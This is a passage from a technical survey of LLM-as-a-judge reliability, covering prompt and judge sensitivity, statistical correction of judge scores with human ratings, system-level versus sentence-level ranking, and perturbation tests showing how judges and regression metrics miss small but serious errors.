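Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the table, but on JudgeBench it is by far the most sensitive to the order of the answers, so it makes the same mistake every time. A user who tested only repeatability would choose it over Claude Opus 4.6. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports consistency separately from agreement with humans. It has two small open models score each answer three times from 0 to 100.

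Some statistics with "reliability" in their name measure neither calibration nor consistency across runs, prompts or judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient that educational testers use to check whether a test's items correlate with each other. KR-20 was 0.5223 when computed from Claude Haiku 4.5's yes-or-no verdicts on rubric items, and 0.5231 when computed from error-free verdicts on the same responses. A reader could take 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge, but a perfect judge would have got almost the same figure because the coefficient mostly reflects the responses and the rubric.

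### Changing the prompt

In their relabelling experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the digits of a five-level rubric with letters or Roman numerals. They also changed the order in which the prompt lists the levels. The table shows results for answers from BiGGen Bench, which has human ratings. It gives the share of scores that differed from those under the ordinary prompt, and the Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

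| Prompt | GPT-4o, scores changed | GPT-4o, correlation | Qwen3-8B, scores changed | Qwen3-8B, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Levels from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Listing the levels from best to worst in the prompt changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores and slightly improved its correlation with human ratings. Both can happen because the old and new scores contain a lot of error, and the new prompt replaced some errors with others of about the same size. Most changes were small. When the order was reversed for GPT-4o, the scores that changed moved by 1.2 levels on average. The wording matters a good deal to someone who rejects every answer below 4, even though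 it has little effect on the correlation.

Li and colleagues did not use a second run of the ordinary prompt as a baseline, so some of these changes may be run-to-run noise.

Examples in the prompt have a stronger effect on scores than its wording. Li and colleagues noticed that adding one sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt of a judge for financial advice shifted its scores for unrelated answers. They then tested reference answers labelled with each score. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give the new answer a similar score, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reference answer labelled 5 changed between 35% and 49% of scores, more than most rewordings did. But the resulting scores also had some of the best correlations with human ratings, so a change in scores can be an improvement, because the judge can learn from a perfect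 answer what to look for.

A judge can also anchor on its own earlier scores. GPT-4's near-identical ratings for coherence and consistency, described in the previous section, are one sign of this. Stureborg and colleagues also varied the position of coherence among four qualities that GPT-3.5 Turbo rated in one reply. The Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. Asking for each quality in a separate request avoids the problem but takes four times as many requests.

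### Changing the judge

Changing the judge can change a model's measured accuracy. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compressed language models could still answer numerical questions about financial reports. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced DeepSeek's V4 Pro as the judge of whether each answer was correct, the models' measured accuracy rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. These figures are averages of right-or-wrong verdicts, and quality ratings leave more room for disagreement.

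The two judges agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers then labelled 504 of the answers without seeing either verdict, including all 252 on which the judges disagreed. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. Despite this similar accuracy, DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the human and Claude more lenient, so switching from DeepSeek to Claude could add 15 points to a model's result.

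Comparisons between models were more consistent across the two judges. Ye and colleagues compressed the same model with the same method but different sample texts, and every statistically significant difference between the resulting versions remained significant, in the same direction, under the second judge. But scores shifted by 4 points for one model and 15 for another, so a small difference between those two could have reversed.

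### Correcting scores with human ratings

If a judge's scores are off in a regular way, a sample of texts with human ratings makes it possible to correct them afterwards, without retraining the model. The simplest correction is a straight line, *g*(*s*) = *a* + *bs*. Its least-squares slope and intercept are

*b* = *r* σ(*y*) / σ(*s*) and *a* = mean(*y*) − *b* × mean(*s*),

where *r* is the correlation between scores and ratings and σ is a standard deviation. For the five-text example introduced with the agreement measures, *b* is 4.41 and *a* is about −333, so the line turns an 80 into 20.3 and a 95 into 86.5.

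Quantile matching instead gives each score the human rating that has the same rank in its own distribution. Let *F*_J(*s*) be the share of the judge's scores that are at or below *s*, and *F*_H the same for human ratings. The correction is

*g*(*s*) = *F*_H⁻¹(*F*_J(*s*)).

In the example, three of the five scores are at or below 90, so *F*_J(90) = 0.6. The lowest rating with 60% of the human ratings at or below it is 60, so a score of 90 becomes 60.

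| Text | Human rating | Judge's score | Straight line | Quantile matching | Average rating at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 20.3 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 85 | 42.4 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 64.4 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 95 | 86.5 | 95 | 87.5 |
| E | 95 | 95 | 86.5 | 95 | 87.5 |
| RMSE | | 35.6 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Both corrections remove most of the error, but they were fitted to these same texts and would probably do worse on new ones. The last column replaces each score with the average human rating of the texts that received it. This is calibrated by definition, and no other function of the score has a lower squared error on these texts. It still leaves an RMSE of 4.7, because D and E both scored 95 and any function of the score must give them the same corrected value, even though their human ratings differ.

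Quantile matching has a second limit. It uses only the two distributions and ignores which score belongs to which rating, so it restores the human spread however poorly the judge predicts. Suppose that scores and ratings are jointly normal with a positive correlation *r*, and scale both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Quantile matching then leaves the scores as they are, and the expected squared error is

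E[(*y* − *s*)²] = 1 + 1 − 2*r* = 2 − 2*r*.

The best linear prediction is *rs*, with an expected squared error of

E[(*y* − *rs*)²] = 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*².

With a correlation of *r* = 0.6, quantile matching has a squared error of 0.80 times the variance of the human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the linear prediction. The linear prediction has a lower error because it shrinks the scores towards the average, which is the optimal compression described earlier. When the correlation is below 0.5, quantile matching has a larger error than giving every text the average rating, which has an error equal to the variance. If a judge scored texts at random, quantile matching would still give its scores the same distribution as the human ratings, but the error would be twice the variance.

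Quantile matching makes sense when the goal is to estimate the distribution of ratings, such as the share of answers that people would rate below 3. The linear map is the safer default for predicting the rating of a particular text if the ratings are roughly normal.

### How many human ratings a correction needs

In November 2026, *Quantiles, Not Points* compared 17 correction methods on five collections of English texts that humans had rated from 1 to 5. The main judges were GPT-5, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 30B. The researchers held back 30% of the texts for testing. The table gives medians for some of the methods, and its figures for uncorrected scores are calculated from the improvements the study reports. The distance between distributions is how many levels, on average, the judge's scores would have to move to match the human distribution.

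| Method | Average absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching on score distributions | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Few-shot exemplars | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Straight line fitted by cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.32 | 47% |

Quantile matching ranked first overall. One of the measures, the distance between the distributions, favours it because matching quantiles minimises that distance. Its absolute error was also within 0.01 of the best method's, which is more surprising because in the normal model a linear prediction would have an absolute error about 11% lower at *r* = 0.6. However, the ratings are far from normal, since they have only five levels and most fall on two or three of them. The study did not report squared error.

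The line fitted by cross-entropy did worst of these methods. *Quantiles, Not Points* attributes this to the loss, which ignores the distance between scores. Critics of next-token training make the same criticism. But this method could also make only straight-line corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its worse performance comes from the loss.

Correction did not improve discrimination. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. This is almost inevitable for any correction that never reverses the order of two scores.

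The methods needed few human ratings. Those that fit all their data at once reduced their absolute error by only 4.3% when given ten times as many ratings. Methods that update after each new rating typically came within 5% of the full-data error after about a quarter to a third of the ratings. The quantile method needed about 1% of them on news summaries and 9% on dialogues. Stopping after 200 ratings left a median error 5–6% above the error at each run's best point, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Because the researchers identified that best point in hindsight, stopping early probably increases error by less than this in practice.

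The choice of texts mattered more than the number of labels. On BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric, no method reached the 5% band with any amount of data. A score of 4 may need opposite corrections under different rubrics, and a single map has to average them. Correction also brought cheaper judges closer to expensive ones, closing 84% of the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5. It widened the gap for the very small Qwen3.5 2B, possibly because up to 20% of its replies contained no usable score.

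### Modelling the gap between judge and human

A map that sees only the score treats a long answer that scored 4 exactly like a short answer that scored 4. If the judge overrates long answers, the two need different corrections. Maia Polo and colleagues handle this with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that a human rating reflects an underlying quality *Z*ʰ, a number on an unlimited scale, and that the judge's score reflects a distorted version of it,

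*Z*ˡ = β*Z*ʰ + γ · *X*,

where *X* lists features that might mislead the judge, such as length or sentiment. Cutoffs α₁ < α₂ < … divide the scale into the levels of the rating. For every level *k* except the lowest and highest, the probability that a human gives it is

*P*(*k*) = σ(αₖ₊₁ − *Z*ʰ) − σ(αₖ − *Z*ʰ),

where σ here stands for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The judge has cutoffs of its own, so it can be stricter or more generous at each level. Fitting takes three steps:

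1. Obtain the judge's probability for each score, either directly from the model or from repeated runs.
2. Find the value of *Z*ˡ for each text, and the judge's cutoffs, that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Use texts with human ratings to estimate β, γ and the human cutoffs.

The corrected quality is then (*Z*ˡ − γ · *X*) / β. Suppose β is 1 and the judge adds 0.5 for every hundred words. If a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer both have a *Z*ˡ of 2.0, their corrected qualities are 1.5 and 0.5. Bridge can therefore separate texts that a correction based only on the printed score would leave tied. It also provides a significance test for each feature, so a researcher can check whether length biases the judge relative to people.

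Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on BiGGen Bench and on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. After correction with a small number of human labels, the judges agreed with people more often and gave better-calibrated probabilities. Some improvement remained when the correction used no features. The method depends on someone specifying the right features in advance and on the distortion being linear.

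### Why weak scores can rank whole systems

A judge with a poor record on single texts can be very good at telling which of two translation systems is better. Write the score of system *i* on sentence *j* as

*s*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢⱼ + *b* + *c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the human rating, *b* is a bias towards all texts, *c*ᵢ is an extra bias towards system *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over *n* sentences and subtracting one system's average from the other's gives the true difference in quality, plus *c*₁ − *c*₂, plus noise with a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). The uniform bias *b* cancels. The noise shrinks as the test set grows. The difference in the system biases stays the same size, however many sentences there are.

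Suppose system A is exactly 2 points better than system B on every sentence. The judge scores both systems 10 points too high, and its noise has a standard deviation of 20 points. The table gives the chance that the judge ranks A above B, first with these errors alone and then if it overrates B by another 3 points.

| Sentences | Same bias for both systems | B overrated by a further 3 points |
|---|---|---|
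| 1 | 53% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.02% |

When the judge compares the two systems on one sentence, it is right barely more often than chance. Over 1,000 sentences it is almost always right, provided its bias is the same for both systems. If it favours B by 3 points, a larger test set makes it more likely to pick the wrong system.

In *ListQA*, 10–14% of the individual scores changed at least once in five runs, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than the 0.027 gap between the closest two of the three models. Smaller test sets leave more noise in the averages. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. The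 judge could therefore separate strong models from weak ones but could not reliably rank neighbours.

In the best-known example from translation, Kocmi and Federmann found that a GPT-4 judge outperformed other metrics at ranking systems but not at scoring single sentences. It ordered 89.8% of system pairs as human experts did when it had a reference translation and 87.6% without one, both higher than any metric in the previous year's WMT competition. On single sentences, the judge with references had a Kendall correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38, slightly below the best trained metrics. Without references, about 60% of its scores were 95, yet no two systems tied, because the share of 95s differed between systems. For example, if one system gets a 95 on 65% of sentences and another on 55%, and all other scores are 80, their averages are 89.75 and 88.25.

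Later results for single sentences were often weaker. Cui cites work from 2024 that found correlations of about 0.2 and sometimes below zero, mostly with models that are small and old by current standards. In the 2025 WMT competition, which covered 16 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues found that LLM-based judges took the top places at the system level, but three older metrics that compare the translation with a human reference did so on single segments. One of these, chrF, only counts shared character sequences. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't claim to have explained it. Many of the LLM-based entries worked without a reference, which put them at a disadvantage. The organisers also collected human ratings only for the sentences that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, which may have helped chrF.

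A 2026 review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, describes a similar gap in another translation study, with accuracies of 83–88% for systems and about 51–55% for segments.

The 2026 competition looks better for LLM judges. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a guide to the conference, lists the official findings under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives results for its own LLM-based evaluator on the competition's test in eight language directions. The evaluator scored 0.920 at the system level, against 0.924 for the best entry. This measure gives partial credit according to how clear the difference between two systems is. All the LLM-based evaluators in the comparison clearly beat chrF and two widely used trained metrics. The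 organisers had changed the segment-level measure since 2025, so these results don't show how much the judges improved.

LLM scores for single texts can also correlate strongly with human ratings. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of translations tailored to a particular audience, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated translations into five languages without a reference. Its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at 0.73 or more for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The study gives 0.48 as a typical correlation between two human raters using the same type of rating. The higher figures don't mean that the model is a better judge than a person, because they come from a different collection of texts, and correlations rise when the texts differ more in quality.

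The remaining danger at the system level is a bias that differs between systems, which has known causes. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text in which a language model can easily predict each next word. Summaries that GPT-4 gave a 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those that experts gave a 5. Among summaries with a score of 2, the order was reversed, at 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. A system that writes more predictably could therefore gain points on every sentence. So could a system trained to maximise the judge's own scores, an approach some teams at WMT used in 2025.

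Remapping the scores does not remove this kind of bias, because a map fitted to all systems together converts a 90 to the same value regardless of which system received it. Researchers need human ratings of each system's output to estimate the bias.

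## Why small but serious errors barely change the score

A judge that ranks translation systems well can still be useless for checking the dose in a single translated medicine leaflet. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and makes the leaflet dangerous. A subtle error here means a small change in wording that has a large effect on correctness, such as a wrong number, a dropped "not" or a proof step that doesn't follow. The translation test set *ACES* (2022) focuses on accuracy errors partly because they can be dangerous in medical and legal texts.

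Researchers use perturbation tests to measure how judges respond to such errors. They insert a known error into a text, have the judge score both versions, and check whether the score falls.

### Three failures with the same result

If the score stays the same, the judge may have missed the error, or detected it and subtracted too little. It may also have lowered its estimate by less than one step of the scale, which leaves the printed score unchanged.

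A researcher can test whether a judge notices an inserted error by asking it to list the text's errors and checking whether that one is included. Some judges can find an error when asked but overlook it when they score. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Liu and Shah inserted errors into 13 short papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers but did better when asked specifically for errors.

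A researcher can test whether a judge subtracts too little by taking only the texts where its explanation names the error and comparing its deduction with that of human graders. Another way is to tell the judge about the error. *ErrEval* (2026) did this with Llama 3 as a judge of automatically written questions. In one case, the judge gave a lower and more accurate score after being told that the question asked for information missing from the source text. But when told that another question had no error, it raised the score from 1 to 3. A judge may just be following what it is told, so a lower score after a hint is weak evidence that it understood the error.

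A researcher can detect a drop smaller than one step of the scale by comparing the expected scores of the two versions, which may differ even when the most likely score is the same.

Run-to-run noise makes all of this harder to see. Suppose a judge notices an error in 30% of runs and subtracts one point when it does, so the average drop is 0.3 points. Suppose also that its scores for any text vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a researcher scores each version once and the noise follows a bell curve, the flawed version gets the lower score only 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the judge ignored the error completely. The difference between two single scores has a variance of

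0.8² + 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.49,

where the last term arises because the judge notices the error only sometimes. For the average drop to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs 4 × 1.49 / 0.3², or about 66, runs of each version. The average also can't distinguish between the failures, since a judge that always noticed the error and subtracted 0.3 points would produce the same figure.

Small judges can be this noisy even when the difference between two texts is large. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 493 pairs of answers, each with one answer written to satisfy a rubric and one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. If chance produces right and wrong changes equally often, the judge responded to the difference itself in only about 20%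 of pairs.

### The 2024 checklist study

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known perturbation test of LLM judges. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then inserted errors of 22 types into its own answers. Graduate students checked that each error deserved a lower score. The final set has 1,884 flawed answers and 516 answers with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases.

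GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. The table shows how often it failed to lower its score for some of the error types when the prompt asked only for a score.

| Inserted error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 14% |
| Wrong formula | 17% |
| Wrong calculation, such as 2 + 3 = 6 | 19% |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44% |
| Fact replaced by its opposite | 57% |
| Wrong name | 67% |
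| Wrong number in a factual answer | 70% |
| Spelling error | 89% |
| Important fact removed | 94% |

The judge caught most wrong calculations but missed most wrong numbers in factual answers. One likely reason is that a reader can check 2 + 3 = 6 from the text alone, but has to know the date to notice that 1887 should be 1987. When a fact has been removed, there is nothing in the text to check.

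*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this idea more directly. Before scoring, it sorted 49 categories of error by whether the evidence for the error lies inside or outside the text being judged. It then compared the share of errors the judge found with and without the source document. Adding the document raised that share by 0.21 where the evidence was entirely outside the text and lowered it by 0.10 where the evidence was entirely inside. A source document can therefore supply missing evidence, but it may also distract the judge from errors in the text itself.

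Doddapaneni and colleagues also compared prompts. The next table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score, including for harmless changes, which should not have lowered it.

| Prompt | Factual errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 33% | 78% | 17% |
| Score and explanation | 46% | 75% | 29% |
| With a rubric | 27% | 67% | 4% |
| With a named quality to assess | 26% | 57% | 4% |
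| With a rubric and a named quality | 24% | 63% | 3% |

The results give little support to Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that the simple prompts work better than the detailed ones. With the simple prompts, the judge also marked down far more harmless changes, so some of their apparent successes are probably noise. With an explanation but no rubric, the judge marked down factual errors 17 percentage points more often than harmless changes. With a rubric, the gap was 23 points. This comparison is rough because the errors and the harmless changes were not in matched sets of answers.

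Giving the judge the correct answer as a reference had a much larger effect. GPT-4-Turbo then gave a perfect score to only 11% of the answers with factual errors and 4% of those with reasoning errors. It also withheld a perfect score from 37% of the harmless paraphrases. Llama 3 70B withheld a perfect score from nearly all the answers with errors, but this mostly reflects strictness, since it did the same to 87% of the paraphrases.

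In the study, GPT-4-Turbo seems mostly to have missed the errors rather than detected them and deducted too little. When it gave both versions the same score, a second model checked its explanation for any mention of a mistake. Some explanations did mention an error, but most of the errors that had not lowered the score were not mentioned either. Widening the scale from three levels to five also helped only slightly. However, a short explanation may leave out something the model did detect.

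### What newer judges notice

GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, and later models catch many more errors when given the evidence. In November 2026, Shah, Kakade and Patel, in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on answers that cite an outdated document, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judge saw a question about a particular date, an answer citing one standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, with no sentence mentioning the replacement.

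Each flawed answer came with matched correct ones. One cited the same old standard for a date before its replacement existed. Another cited an old standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that objected to any old document would wrongly object to these correct answers. An error counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason for objecting.

In practice, a judge might also receive a register of replaced standards, and such registers are often incomplete. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted half of the replacements from a register, which left 24 replaced standards wrongly listed as in force. They then gave judges the register's entry for the cited standard.

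| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The two strongest judges could find almost every error, but one false line in the prompt suppressed most of their objections. They sometimes still noticed the errors. When Shah and colleagues let judges report that the register conflicted with the evidence, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, although its original verdicts suggested it had missed nearly all of them. The other judges rarely or never reported a conflict.

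After being warned that the register was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were updated but still in force. All of these false alarms involved two standards with nearly identical titles, so the judges may partly have been treating similarity as a sign that one standard had replaced the other.

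Errors in long technical texts are harder to find. Xi and colleagues used LLMs to insert 713 errors into papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. Each error invalidated a central claim. They filtered out edits that were too easy to spot, then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 listed the right passage in its first ten guesses for 39.1% of the papers, and in its first three for 19.2%. Within ten guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%.

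These models were asked to find errors without giving a score, so small deductions or a coarse scale can't explain their failures. The figures date from late 2025, and current models would probably do better. But the figures suggest why an overall score for a long document may not reflect a fatal flaw, since models often missed such flaws even when asked to look for errors.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested judges on transcripts of AI agents at work. They edited 16 transcripts so that the agent's behaviour broke the rubric, and people revised 14 of the edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave the right verdict on 14 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 11. With so few transcripts, a difference of three could easily be chance. On most of their test sets, the judges did worst when only the layout changed, for example through extra blank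 lines. Such changes add noise that can hide the effect of a real error.

### Errors that judges name but hardly punish

*RealMath-Eval* provides the best evidence that judges deduct too little. It uses 224 handwritten solutions to 14 high-school exam problems, with each solution scored by an expert. Four LLM judges analysed each solution against the marking scheme before scoring it. A second person regraded 50 solutions for comparison.

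| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 points or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 82.0% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 |

Human disagreement explains very little of the judges' error here. *RealMath-Eval* also examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini was off by at least 2 points. In the largest group, 26 solutions, the disagreement was about how severely to penalize a mistake.

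In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when the correct expression is sin 2*x*. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" but still gave the solution 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini awarded credit for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong function, whereas the expert considered most of that work worthless. In another case, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general pattern, and then summed a series incorrectly. Gemini identified both problems and gave 10 points, compared with the expert's 5.

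In both cases, the judge found the error but applied a different grading policy. Attempts to fix this with clearer instructions did not help. When Gemini was told to verify the solution before scoring it, the share of its scores that were off by at least 2 points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even with two graded solutions to the same problem in the prompt, Gemini and Qwen matched the expert's score less than 40% of the time.

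Experts sometimes disagree about the right deduction too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 objected that it omitted the decisive legal provision. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the same omission and gave the answer 5.5, close to the examiners' average of 5.3. Its deduction was far too small by the strictest examiner's standard but too large by the other two's.

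A judge's score can also fail to match the judge's reasoning. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written analysis and score were frequently inconsistent, and they replaced the model with Opus 4.5 in the agent test. They did not see this inconsistency in the other models.

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how an error affects the rating inside two small open judge models, Themis and Prometheus. They inserted eight kinds of error into news summaries and ran each judge on the original and flawed versions. They then copied internal values from the original run into the flawed run, one place at a time, and measured how much of the original rating this restored.

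In both models, the first few of the 32 layers responded at the altered word. In Themis, layers 13 to 15 passed this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, and the rating formed around layer 26. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or a negated statement, a 3 to those with a wrong number and a 4 to those with a wrong verb tense. Prometheus also lowered its ratings most for swapped names and negations. Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the rating changed, so these results show how much the judges subtract when an error registers, but not how often one fails to register.

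### Does a preference for predictable text explain it?

An LLM might overlook a fluent error because it favours text that it finds easy to predict. As the previous section mentioned, GPT-4's coherence scores show such a preference for text with low perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

so a lower value means a more predictable text. Stureborg and colleagues, who call the preference a familiarity bias, also have data on three other qualities. The table shows how much higher the average perplexity was for summaries rated 2 than for summaries rated 5.

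| Quality | GPT-4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.81 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 2.02 | 0.88 |
| Consistency with the source | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 1.44 | 1.32 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, so part of the pattern may reflect that better writing is easier to predict. GPT-4 differed from the experts most on coherence and much less on consistency, the quality that a wrong number or name should affect. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, which experts did not do. That is better evidence of bias, because an article's wording is a poor guide to the quality of its summary.

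This preference for predictable text can explain why a fluent text starts with a high score, but not why an error fails to lower it. Suppose a 60-token summary has a perplexity of 6, and one word with a probability of 0.2 is replaced by a wrong one with a probability of 0.02. Ignoring any effect on later words, the perplexity rises by a factor of 10^(1/60), to about 6.24. The texts that GPT-4 scored 4 and 5 for coherence had average perplexities of 6.44 and 5.34. One surprising word hardly changes the average, so a judge that relied on overall predictability would barely react to it. A judge that checked facts would still catch the error, even if it preferred predictable text.

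Two other results count against familiarity as the main cause. In the checklist study, GPT-4-Turbo missed more spelling errors than wrong numbers, although a misspelling such as "Tocixity" is usually harder to predict than a wrong year. *RealMath-Eval* found that students' erroneous steps were much less predictable to language models than errors in LLM-written solutions. A preference for predictable text should have made the judges harsh on the students, but in all four cases the study describes in detail, Gemini was too generous. Rewriting 72 badly misjudged solutions in a standard format left the scores for 89% of them off by at least 2 points.

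Stureborg and colleagues did not change a text's perplexity while holding its quality fixed. A direct test would insert errors that are equally serious but differ in predictability into the same text, then compare how much each lowers the score.

### Metrics trained with a regression loss

If next-token training caused judges to miss small errors, metrics trained to minimise numerical error should catch them. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) tested this with COMET, a widely used translation metric. COMET compares a translation with its source and a reference, then scores it using a regression head trained on human ratings, so small deductions aren't lost by rounding to a coarse scale.

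To see which mistakes a metric would miss, Amrhein and Sennrich generated 100 candidate translations of each sentence and used the metric to select the one most similar, on average, to the others. One translation selected with COMET said a musician left a band in 1980, when the source said 1970. About 7% of the numbers were wrong in translations selected with one version of COMET, and about 17% with another. Under 5% were wrong with BLEU and chrF++, simple metrics that count words or characters shared with a reference.

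They then changed one detail of a good translation at a time and measured how far COMET's score fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing the whole translation with an unrelated sentence lowered it by more than 1.2. Switching to a second, equally valid human translation moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average, about three times as much as changing a number.

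One explanation is that wrong numbers were too rare in COMET's training data. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to the original 640,000 examples and gave the altered translations lower target scores. With the largest penalty, the retrained metric was more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same changes in nouns. But it still reacted too little to a single wrong digit and selected more translations with wrong numbers than the simple metrics did.

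Training on squared error does little to teach a model to catch rare mistakes. Suppose that 1% of training texts contain a wrong number that should lower the score by 20 points, and that the model misses all of them. This adds 0.01 × 20² = 4 to its average squared error. If its typical error is 16 points, its average squared error is 256, so learning to catch every wrong number would reduce that average by less than 2%. Human raters may also penalize such errors inconsistently, a possibility Amrhein and Sennrich left for future work.

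Later regression metrics vary widely in how well they detect such errors. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran the metrics from the 2023 WMT competition on 36,476 pairs of translations, one good and one incorrect. One category of 10,270 pairs contains wrong numbers, names, dates and units, as well as nonsense words. The table converts their correlation measure into the share of these pairs in which the metric scored the good translation higher, counting ties as failures.

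| Metric | How it works | Good translation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-c | Regression, built on the language model mT5 | 88% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | Regression and error marking | 78% |
| GEMBA-MQM | GPT-4 prompted to mark errors | 65% |
| COMET-22 | Regression and marking of wrong words | 56% |
| BLEU | Word overlap with a reference | 29% |

COMET-22 did little better than chance, while MetricX-23-c was right in most cases. Both learned from human ratings through regression, so other differences must matter a great deal, such as model size and training data, which for MetricX also included synthetic examples. The prompted GPT-4 metric fell between the two, but the tie rule may have hurt its result, because a metric that counts errors often gives two translations the same score.

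BLEU did so badly because, in many of the tests, the incorrect translation copies more of the reference's wording than the good one does. In the hardest tests, the incorrect translation differs from the reference only in one name, such as "Garza" instead of "Madonna", while the good translation uses different words throughout. Neural metrics that use a reference also did worse the more closely the incorrect translation resembled the reference, compared with the good one.

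A regression loss is therefore not enough to make a metric sensitive to small errors. COMET misses them even though it doesn't generate its scores as text, so the problem isn't limited to models that do. These results are weaker evidence about scalar reward models, which also output a single number but usually learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than from ratings.

Token prediction may still be part of the cause. COMET is built on XLM-R, which was first trained to fill in missing words, a task that also uses cross-entropy. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that this stage gave different numbers and rare names very similar internal representations, which later training on ratings could not easily separate. If they are right, learning to predict words causes part of the problem, and replacing the loss only when training the judge would not remove that part.

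## Reading the score from probabilities and internal states

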